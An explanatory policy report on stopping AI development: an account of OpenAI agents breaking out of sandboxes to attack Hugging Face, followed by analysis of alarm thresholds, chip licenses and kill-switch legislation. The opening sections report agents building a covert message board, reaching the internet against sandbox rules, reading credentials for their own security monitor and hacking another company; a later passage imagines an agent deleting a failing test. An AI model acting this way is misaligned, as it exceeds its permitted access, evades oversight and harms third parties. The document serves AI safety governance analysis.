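In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. On May 12 an agent left a note there asking whether anyone had found a missing file. Other agents began leaving messages too, and by May 26 one had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

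An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

By July 4 the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security team closed one of the holes and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

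Many of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. From July 10, the agents looked for solutions elsewhere by using exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

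About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after another alarm, and linked the attack to its own agents on July 20.

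On June 27, the monitor worked but human judgment failed. An automatic rule that stopped any evaluation in which an agent reached the internet without permission would not have required anyone to understand what the agents were doing, and it would have fired in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

That rule is easy to write now. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A list of forbidden behavior written in April might have left out message boards and included many harmless things that set off alarms every day. But unauthorized internet access is an obvious item for such a list, since a sandbox is meant to prevent it.

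Serious breaches of this kind may also be rare enough to make a strict rule tolerable. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. That is roughly one incident per 35,000 records. This rate excludes false alarms, and a rule that fired at the first unauthorized connection would fire more often.

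The incident also suggests that an AI system might disable the detectors monitoring it, a weakness that sensors for missiles and share prices don't have. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Sabin's account does not suggest that they used these credentials to disable the tool. But a more capable model might, and then every detector connected to the tool could fail at once.

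### The cost of each mistake

Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. Even for OpenAI, the missed alarm probably disrupted its work more than a needless halt would have. Stopping one evaluation on June 27 would have delayed some test results. Instead, the company had to quarantine a model, rebuild parts of its security and delay its most important training runs, though it says some of the new safeguards were also a response to the abilities of its next model.

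The comparison depends on how often the danger is real, as Larkmoor's numbers illustrate. As before, a halt causes a loss of 30, and continuing when the danger is real causes society a loss of 200, so a halt is justified if the chance of danger is above 15 percent. If the danger is real in one trial out of every 100, an alarm from a single detector would be right about 31 percent of the time, well above that threshold.

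If any one of three independent detectors can stop training, Larkmoor can expect about six needless halts in 100 trials. On average, the loss would be about 175 from needless halts and only 0.2 from missed dangers. Requiring two detectors to agree is clearly better, because it cuts the loss from needless halts to about 3.5 and raises the loss from missed dangers only to about 5.6.

If the danger would instead cost society 10,000, missed dangers would cost 280 with voting, but only 10 if any one detector were enough to trigger a halt. The more sensitive rule is then better, despite its six needless halts. The two rules are equally good when the harm is a little over 6,000. People who expect AI to cause ordinary accidents will therefore want different triggers from people who expect it to threaten human survival, even if they agree about every detector's error rate.

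The length of the halt matters just as much, because these figures assume that every false trigger stops Larkmoor's training for six months. If an alarm first stopped training for a week, at a cost of about 1.2, and that was long enough to find out whether the danger was real, the more sensitive rule would become the better one once the harm reached roughly 250.

A week would be too short to settle an ambiguous laboratory trial, but it might have been enough at OpenAI. Investigators there took a day to connect the July 19 alarm to the attack on Hugging Face, although Hugging Face's earlier announcement of the attack helped them.

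## Can computing hardware enforce a halt by itself?

When OpenAI's monitor raised the alarm on June 27, the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. If the alarm had directly cut off the machines running it, the evaluation would have stopped regardless of their decision. Engineers already know how to cut off machines at many points. They have also designed chips that would stop on their own unless given permission to continue.

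### Where someone can pull the plug

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and networks it acts through. Somebody has technical control of the switch at each level, but not always the developer. If Larkmoor rents its chips, for example, Larkmoor can cancel its training run, the cloud company can suspend Larkmoor's account, a network operator can block its traffic, and the owner of the data center can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

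Broader actions affect more bystanders. Blocking one internet address may stop a single criminal who is misusing a public model. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, several owners may have to act together, and more disruption may be justified. Whoever orders the shutdown has to find out where the incident is coming from, how to end it with the least disruption, who controls the switch, and how to check that it worked. For about ten days after OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, neither company could have identified the source of the attack.

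A promise to stop training is simpler in this respect, because everyone knows where Larkmoor's training run is. But at each of these levels, the chips keep working until someone acts. Larkmoor has its usual reasons not to act, and a cloud company has a reason too if it earns money from Larkmoor.

### A permit that runs out

An expiring license reverses this. CNAS (2024), the think tank that proposed operating licenses for AI chips, describes a security module that lets a chip work only while it has a current key from the manufacturer or a regulator, much like a software subscription. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version. It would run in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip:

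1. When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for a license. This is a small file that names the chip and gives it an allowance, for instance 10¹⁵ clock cycles.
2. The chip checks that the license is for this chip, that it has not used the license before, and that the regulator's digital signature is genuine. Only someone with the regulator's secret key can produce the signature, but any chip can check it.
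3. If the license passes, the chip records it as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If there is none, it does no more work until someone supplies one.

A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up 10¹⁵ cycles in about a week.

Suppose Larkmoor's chips have such licenses when 7 percent of its volunteers succeed. Training stops when the licenses run out, without an order from the regulator, even if its officials disagree about the result, wait for legal advice, or don't answer the phone. Larkmoor has to win the argument before it can keep training, so dragging it out no longer helps. The automatic budget cuts of 2013 put Congress in a similar position.

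There is also an engineering reason for this arrangement. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. A chip that needs regular permission to run will stop there without a signal.

Automating license renewals can easily remove this advantage. Renewing licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips every week would be tedious, so Petrie's 2024 design allows most of the work to be automated, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that approvals could be automatic under normal conditions. But if a server renews every license until an official tells it not to, training again continues by default, and the official has to take the unpopular step of stopping it. One remedy would be to make the server's authority to renew licenses expire, say every three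 months, unless officials had reviewed Larkmoor's latest trial and extended that authority.

In a 2025 paper, Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken network connection, or deliver new licenses by satellite or on a storage device, before anyone's work stops. But longer licenses delay a real halt, and stored licenses delay it further. If each chip held four spare weekly licenses, Larkmoor could keep training for up to five weeks after the regulator stopped signing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more.

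A week's delay is tolerable for a training run that lasts months but far too long for an agent that is attacking another company, so an expiring license can't replace the faster switches at the network and account levels.

### Three keys out of five

Whoever holds the regulator's key can halt or restart every chip that accepts it. Both of Petrie's designs therefore allow for several key holders, a set number of whom must sign each license.

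Suppose five institutions hold one key each, and Larkmoor needs signatures from any three of them at each renewal to continue. Stopping it therefore requires three holders to withhold their signatures. Suppose also that when the danger is real, each holder has a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure and signing anyway. When there is no danger, each has a 10 percent chance of failing to sign, perhaps through a mistake or an absence. If the holders act independently, the chances at each renewal are as follows.

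| Signatures needed | Chips keep running despite real danger | Chips stop needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One holder only | 20% | 10% |
| Two of five | 26% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Three of five is better than a single holder in both respects. It also copes fairly well when something happens to one of the five:

- If one holder refuses every renewal, the other four can still keep harmless work going, but the chance of a needless halt rises from 0.9 to 5.2 percent.
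- If someone coerces one holder into signing, Larkmoor needs only two of the other four. The chance that it continues despite real danger rises from 5.8 to 18 percent.
- If one holder disappears along with its key, the effect is the same as a permanent refusal. If two disappear, each of the remaining three has a veto. If three disappear, nobody can renew anything, and the chips stop for good unless the designers provided backup keys or a way to replace them.

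Frequent renewals multiply the chances of error. With weekly licenses, a 0.9 percent chance of a needless halt at each renewal becomes a 36 percent chance of at least one in a year. In a six-month halt for a real danger, Larkmoor could apply 26 times and would have about a 79 percent chance of wrongly getting at least one renewal. But each mistake would last only until the next renewal, so Larkmoor would gain about a week and a half of training on average. By contrast, an executive who cancels a halt in the ordinary way may cancel all of it.

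As with the voting detectors, the weakest assumption is that the five institutions are independent. If one government funds all of them, a determined president could pressure them all in the same week.

### What a chip can find out

A license enforces a decision but provides no evidence for making it. Hardware can provide some of that evidence, mainly about how much computation a chip has done, where it is and which other chips it works with.

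Measuring a training run's total computation from a single chip is difficult because each chip performs only a small share of it. If Larkmoor spreads 10²⁶ operations over 100,000 chips, each performs 10²¹. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about twelve days to do that many, whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

A more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors it. These processors would attach a running count of operations to each intermediate result, so that anyone could add up the total behind a finished model. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) also proposes that the hardware could require sufficiently large training runs to include a standard set of tests. This would automate part of the measurement, though it could not replace a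 laboratory trial with volunteers. The report expresses confidence that some version is feasible but says several technical problems remain.

Location is easier to check. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometers away. Several landmarks can narrow down the position. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, could add the feature with a firmware update. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

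According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not whether it belongs to Larkmoor or to a hospital across town. A location check can't stop anything by itself, but it could help enforce a halt if the regulator refused to renew licenses for chips that had moved somewhere they shouldn't be.

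A third approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, or how many can work together, since large training runs depend on fast links among thousands of chips. Such limits could let small jobs carry on, and data centers could impose some of them with slower cables, without waiting for new chips. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reports that Google DeepMind has shown developers can train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed and get comparable results. A limit set at a tenth of the old requirement would hardly slow a developer using these methods. Slowing that developer would take a lower limit, which might also disrupt ordinary work that runs on several chips.

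### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines these mechanisms in a proposal called the Compute Pause Button. An international body or group of regulators would set a limit on training compute. Chips would enforce the limit through licenses and caps, a global registry would record who made and owned them, and cloud companies would have to verify who their large customers were. Export controls and production quotas would limit the number of chips outside the system. The paper compares enforcement to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying wages, with later audits to catch evasion.

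The comparison shows how much of the system lies outside the chip. Employers can withhold tax automatically only because the tax office knows who they are, and someone still has to set the rate. The paper proposes that experts lower the compute limit as training becomes more efficient, guided by tests of models' capabilities, so the button would have the same measurement problems as any compute threshold. The paper doesn't assume that governments are willing to build any of this.

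The parts are at very different stages.

| Mechanism | Stage |
|---|---|
| Suspending accounts, blocking addresses, disconnecting machines | In everyday use |
| Location records for AI chips | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| Expiring license in firmware | Published design, with similar commercial licenses in use |
| Limits on linking chips | Proposed, partly achievable with existing equipment |
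| License circuits inside future chips | Published design |
| FlexHEG, including tallies across a whole training run | Early research, probably several years from use |
| Compute Pause Button | Policy proposal |

The closest things to prototypes of an expiring license are commercial. Intel sells server processors with features it can unlock later through a license, and in 2021 Nvidia restricted the use of some of its chips for mining cryptocurrency. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a firmware-only proof of concept for AI chips in about three months and that companies could deploy the system within a year, while the secure hardware version would take two to four years. These were rough guesses made without access to the chips' private specifications, but they suggest that the firmware version has been held back more by a lack of demand than by missing technology.

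### What Congress is close to requiring

American lawmakers are much closer to requiring a way to locate AI chips than a way to stop them from running. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by checking their location or by monitoring inventories. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a Brookings scholar who expects President Trump to have to sign the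 package.

The requirement may turn out to be modest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the department a year to impose the requirement and accepted periodic on-site audits as one of several methods. Rehman complains that it did not require the audits to be unannounced.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

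Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On November 30 the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, which shows each chip's location. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool produces records for government audits. Nvidia gave no date for the change.

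The Chip Security Act would not require chipmakers to build in a way to stop a chip. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" and replies that the act forbids such things. But the clause it cites only prevents anyone from reading the act as *requiring* a kill switch. A chipmaker could apparently still add an expiring license voluntarily. The act also covers only chips abroad, so it would not apply to Larkmoor's training run if the company's data center were in Ohio.

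### Old chips and stolen keys

Even if Congress required expiring licenses, the chips already in data centers would not have them. Firmware updates could add them to some of these chips. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used older model, has the necessary security features. Petrie proposes that governments compel owners to install the update where they can, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty.

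The more secure design puts thousands of small license-checking circuits inside each chip, so it works only for future chips. If every new chip has these circuits from 2028 and the world's stock of AI computing power doubles each year, the old chips will make up only a quarter of the total after two years. But if training also becomes three times as efficient each year, the old chips will by then be able to train a model that would have needed nine times as many of them in 2028. They therefore become more dangerous even as their share shrinks, at least if a single developer can gather enough of them.

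People also worry about who would hold the license keys. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argued that the feature would make American chips more expensive and less competitive, and that users at home and abroad would fear the US government could shut down their computing unilaterally. The order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models gives foreign users some grounds for this fear. A government that held the keys could stop any kind of work on a chip, not just two models.

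Requiring three signatures out of five makes it harder for one official to abuse the system, but it would not reassure a German company if all five holders were American. Who should decide on renewals is the hardest part of the design to settle, and better circuits would not settle it. Petrie's papers leave the question open. The earlier one says only that it should probably not be the chipmakers, because of their conflicts of interest.

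An attacker who stole the keys could license any chip and defeat the halt, while one who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Keeping backups in several places protects against destruction but gives thieves more places to steal them from. Using different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage in both cases. The keys would also have to stay well away from the developer's network, because OpenAI's agents found credentials for the company's security monitoring tool on its network.

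The locks are unlikely to be perfect, and the firmware version is more vulnerable to physical tampering than circuits inside the chip would be. But frontier training needs thousands of chips, so defeating the lock on a few of them does little for an attacker. Petrie therefore aims for the later design to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more.

### Sparing the hospital

The same chips that train Larkmoor's next model may also run its current one for hospitals, banks and schools. Petrie's basic license either enables a chip or disables it, whatever the chip is doing. Because each license covers one chip, the regulator could refuse licenses for just the chips used in training, but Larkmoor can move work between chips within minutes.

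Damage to customers makes a halt harder to justify. Stopping Larkmoor's training costs 30, so a halt is worthwhile for society if the chance of a danger that would cost 200 is above 15 percent. If the halt also cuts off customers, at a further cost of 25, the chance has to be above 27.5 percent. Regulators would know this and might renew licenses despite evidence that would have led them to order a halt if it stopped only training.

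*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a less drastic design, in which a chip with an expired license could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. A hospital could then keep its most urgent services going, but Larkmoor could also keep training slowly. FlexHEG could instead require a license only for computations above a certain size, which would exempt a hospital's requests. Larkmoor would then have a reason to split its training into pieces below the limit, and the regulator would need the tally across many chips to notice. That tally still needs years of research.

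## Who could order a stop under current and proposed laws?

Petrie's chip designs do not specify who may refuse to renew a license. Whoever refuses will need legal authority to stop a company's work. American and European officials already have some authority over AI models, and legislators and companies have proposed much more. This section describes seven of these powers as they stood in early December 2026.

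| Law or proposal | Status | What could start a stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force, used in June 2026 | A national security concern | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | In force, with these powers usable since August 2026 | A breach of the developer's duties, or a serious risk | European Commission |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security |
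| Anthropic's October draft | Circulated in Congress, under revision | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request |
| Amodei's blocking power | Outline | An unacceptable risk to the public | The government |
| Amodei's waiting period | Outline | The arrival of a much more capable model | Nobody, except to settle which models count |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Introduced in Congress | The law itself | Congress |

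Five of these require someone to decide at the time that a stop is justified. None of the five ties a stop to a test score or an amount of compute. The waiting period would run for a fixed time, and the Sanders and Casar pause would begin with an act of Congress.

Lawmakers use measured thresholds mostly to decide which companies and models a law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A developer that crosses the EU's compute threshold may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If Larkmoor met all these thresholds and then reported its 7 percent result, an official would still have to decide whether to act on it.

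### What officials can do now

The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted them later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that officials can restrict frontier AI very heavily on national-security grounds, yet no clear body of law governs when they do so or what they must show first. A company in Anthropic's position can't know beforehand what would lead to an order or get one lifted.

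Export controls are also a poor tool for halting development. The June order restricted who could use two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones.

In Europe, the AI Act gives the Commission a more clearly defined power. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to use Article 93 to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also demand safety measures if its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Its AI Office may talk to the developer first, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the decision in the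 EU's courts.

The Commission can restrict or withdraw models on the European market, but the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches that market. The Commission could therefore keep Larkmoor's finished model out of Europe but would have a much weaker basis for stopping the training run.

American officials have no equivalent general power. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump asked companies to let the government examine the hacking abilities of their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, but participation is voluntary.

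In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not be able to find the machines, and on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The paper criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide on a stop and neglecting how to carry it out.

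### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but by then Lieu will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in a House that his party controls.

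Under the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
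- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody intended, changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the kind of incident involving deaths or damage has a numerical threshold, and even when it is met, the Secretary may order a stop but isn't required to. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof beyond the Secretary's determination. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so it could range from suspending one user's account to shutting down the whole system. The department would then have to verify that the company had complied, by inspecting its premises if necessary.

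The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no end date for an order and no condition under which the Secretary must lift it.

If officials do nothing, the system keeps running before the Secretary issues an order and stays off after one. A hesitant department would therefore find it much harder to issue an order than to keep it in place.

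The bill's fines for defying an order, up to $20 million a day, would affect companies very differently. A company earning $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so defiance would be ruinous. One earning $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day and could pay the maximum fine with a fifth of its revenue. But the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and the company would find it much harder to treat a judge's order as a business expense.

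### Would it have covered OpenAI?

The bill might not have applied to the incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. One of the models involved was also unreleased, but the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents broke into another company. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" is a separate exception, which the bill does not define. An official or a judge would have to choose between these readings, and it is hard to see how anyone could have programmed a machine to make that choice.

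The bill is also a poor fit for a promise to stop development. Larkmoor's 7 percent result comes from a structured test, and nobody has been hurt. The bill lists actions that companies must be able to take, including cutting off users and shutting down a system, but the list doesn't mention stopping the training of a new one. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the bill also wouldn't currently affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

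### Blocking a model before it does harm

Anthropic has proposed several versions of broader powers. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with authority to act on them. The risks include AI speeding up its own development, biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

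Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", though it warns against overly broad regulatory power. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes.

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

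The standard of proof can matter as much as who decides. Halting Larkmoor is better for society whenever the chance that the danger is real is above 15 percent. At a 30 percent chance, society's average loss would be 60 from continuing and 30 from halting. But if a court will approve a halt only when the danger is more likely than not to be real, the government would lose the case even though halting would be better. The same would happen at any chance between 15 and 50 percent.

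Legislators could avoid this by requiring proof of the risk instead of the harm. The court would then decide whether the evidence showed more than a 15 percent chance of danger. Requiring the risk to be imminent causes a separate problem, because stopping a model does the most good during training, when it may still be months away from hurting anyone.

Amodei's November essay is closer to the June framework, though the blocking power it proposes would also cover training and internal use. He groups his proposals under five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The embedded evaluators could matter for the blocking power, since an agency that has to justify an order needs evidence the company might not volunteer.

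Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough because companies' incentives don't match the public interest. Larkmoor bears only a tenth of the harm it might cause, so strong liability would help, but a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

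### A pause without a finding of danger

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Officials would have the least opportunity to hesitate if Congress imposed a pause directly, because they would not have to find that a particular model was dangerous. Someone would still have to judge which projects count as advanced and whether a system is a superintelligence.

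Once such a pause was law, a company that wanted to escape it early would need a new act of Congress, as opponents of the 2013 budget cuts did. The pause is also harder to pass because it needs an act of Congress itself. Amodei opposes a pause, and no bill of this kind has become law. But in a September poll cited by Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, half of American adults said that AI development should be paused.

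### California and Britain

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order calling for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures. *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (Chen, 2026) describes a kill switch as part of Newsom's aim. Asking a panel for proposals doesn't give any official the power to stop a model, so California would need a further step to create that power.

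Congress might limit what a state can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing frontier AI, would bar states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would make it harder to support a state stop order that relied on such audits or reports. On November 19, one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the revised text had not been published by late November. Lieu and Amodei both want federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws, though the company has said it will rewrite that part.

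In early September, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch, which they considered a "vital safety net", on powerful AI systems used in Britain (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). By September 14, the government had decided against one for now. Hale (2026) reported the refusal under a headline warning that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

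This is a strong objection to a British halt on development, since the leading developers are mostly American and would carry on. It is much weaker against what the Lords asked for, because a British order could still cut off a system that was causing harm in British hospitals or banks, wherever its developer trained it.

### Why lawmakers leave room for judgment

An order that shuts down a product can destroy much of a company's income, so the company has a strong claim to see the evidence and answer it. In an emergency, American law lets officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), a case about inspectors who could order a coal mine to stop work immediately. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must likewise obey at once, but the department can't fine it without notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

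Officials are also supposed to do no more damage than the danger warrants. The right response may depend on who is using the system that day, which is hard to write into a rule years in advance. The bill would require the department to consider whether customers could switch to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the scenarios behind the bill as science fiction and argues that the switch itself would be the danger. That argument seems exaggerated, since officials would have to use the power proportionately, but a poorly targeted shutdown could still hurt people who depend on the system.

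Finally, courts are used to reviewing decisions that someone has given reasons for. If a machine stopped Larkmoor's training at 5 percent, a judge could check whether the testers had followed the procedure. The more important dispute would be whether 5 percent was a sensible limit, but the regulator would have decided that when it adopted the rule, perhaps years earlier.

None of this makes an automatic trigger unlawful. A bank must stop paying dividends when its capital falls too low, even if no one orders it to. A law could treat an AI company the same way and give it a prompt hearing on whether the measurement that triggered the halt was right. Legislators have probably avoided such triggers for AI mainly because they have no measure for it that they trust as much as a bank's capital ratio.

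### Pressed, captured or slow

The Secretary of Homeland Security earns nothing from Larkmoor's model, but answers to a president who may not want the country's leading AI company to stop while Chinese companies continue. The regulator may also come to share the industry's views, since its evidence comes largely from the companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote two of the proposals for how the regulator should work.

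Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, told Hall that people might have to decide on a shutdown before they had all the information. The AI Kill Switch Act could leave officials waiting for that information, because it would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on July 20, so even if the bill had applied, the company could have waited until August 4 to report it, more than three weeks after the break-in began.

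The June order against Anthropic came three days after Fable 5's release, which suggests that officials can also move fast. They may act more readily on a security scare than on ambiguous test results that accumulate slowly, but one case isn't enough to establish this.

The bill does little about officials who fail to act. The Secretary would have to report to Congress after ordering a stop, but not after deciding against one. FDIC bank examiners now have to justify in writing any decision not to escalate a serious concern. A similar duty in the bill would at least leave a record for Congress to examine if the department had seen a warning and not acted on it.

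### Is the authority too vague?

Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would give the order, since it names the Secretary. It also lists the measures the Secretary can order, but these are very different and the Act leaves open which to choose.

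Their criticism is strongest on the question of when a stop would be justified. Suppose an AI agent at Larkmoor deletes a failing software test so that its code appears to work. Nobody intended that goal, so on a literal reading this is a loss-of-control scenario. If the Secretary could find a covered incident at almost any large developer, the definition would hardly limit the power, and the main limits would be the proportionality requirement and the courts.

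The best reply is that some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can list every dangerous event in advance, as the message board at OpenAI illustrates. Legislators often write a general standard and leave agencies and courts to refine it. The bill would require the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and Congress could require the same for its definition of incidents. Without a new law, officials would keep improvising with powers like export controls, which are even vaguer.

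This reply works fairly well for emergency shutdowns, where the harm is visible and an official can reverse a mistake within days. It is less convincing for a halt in development, which might last for months based on a forecast. Bank supervisors could learn how their rule worked from more than a hundred closures. Because there are only a few frontier companies, the government might issue one or two halt orders a year, and courts would take a long time to work out what an "unacceptable risk" is.

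## Would an automatic halt hold between rival states?

A regulator that suspects Larkmoor of training in secret can go to a judge, search the building and fine the company. Nobody can do this to the United States or China. If the two countries agree to halt frontier development, each has to find out for itself whether the other has stopped. If one country breaks the agreement, the other's most obvious response is to resume training, which helps only if it learns of the breach before its rival has overtaken it.

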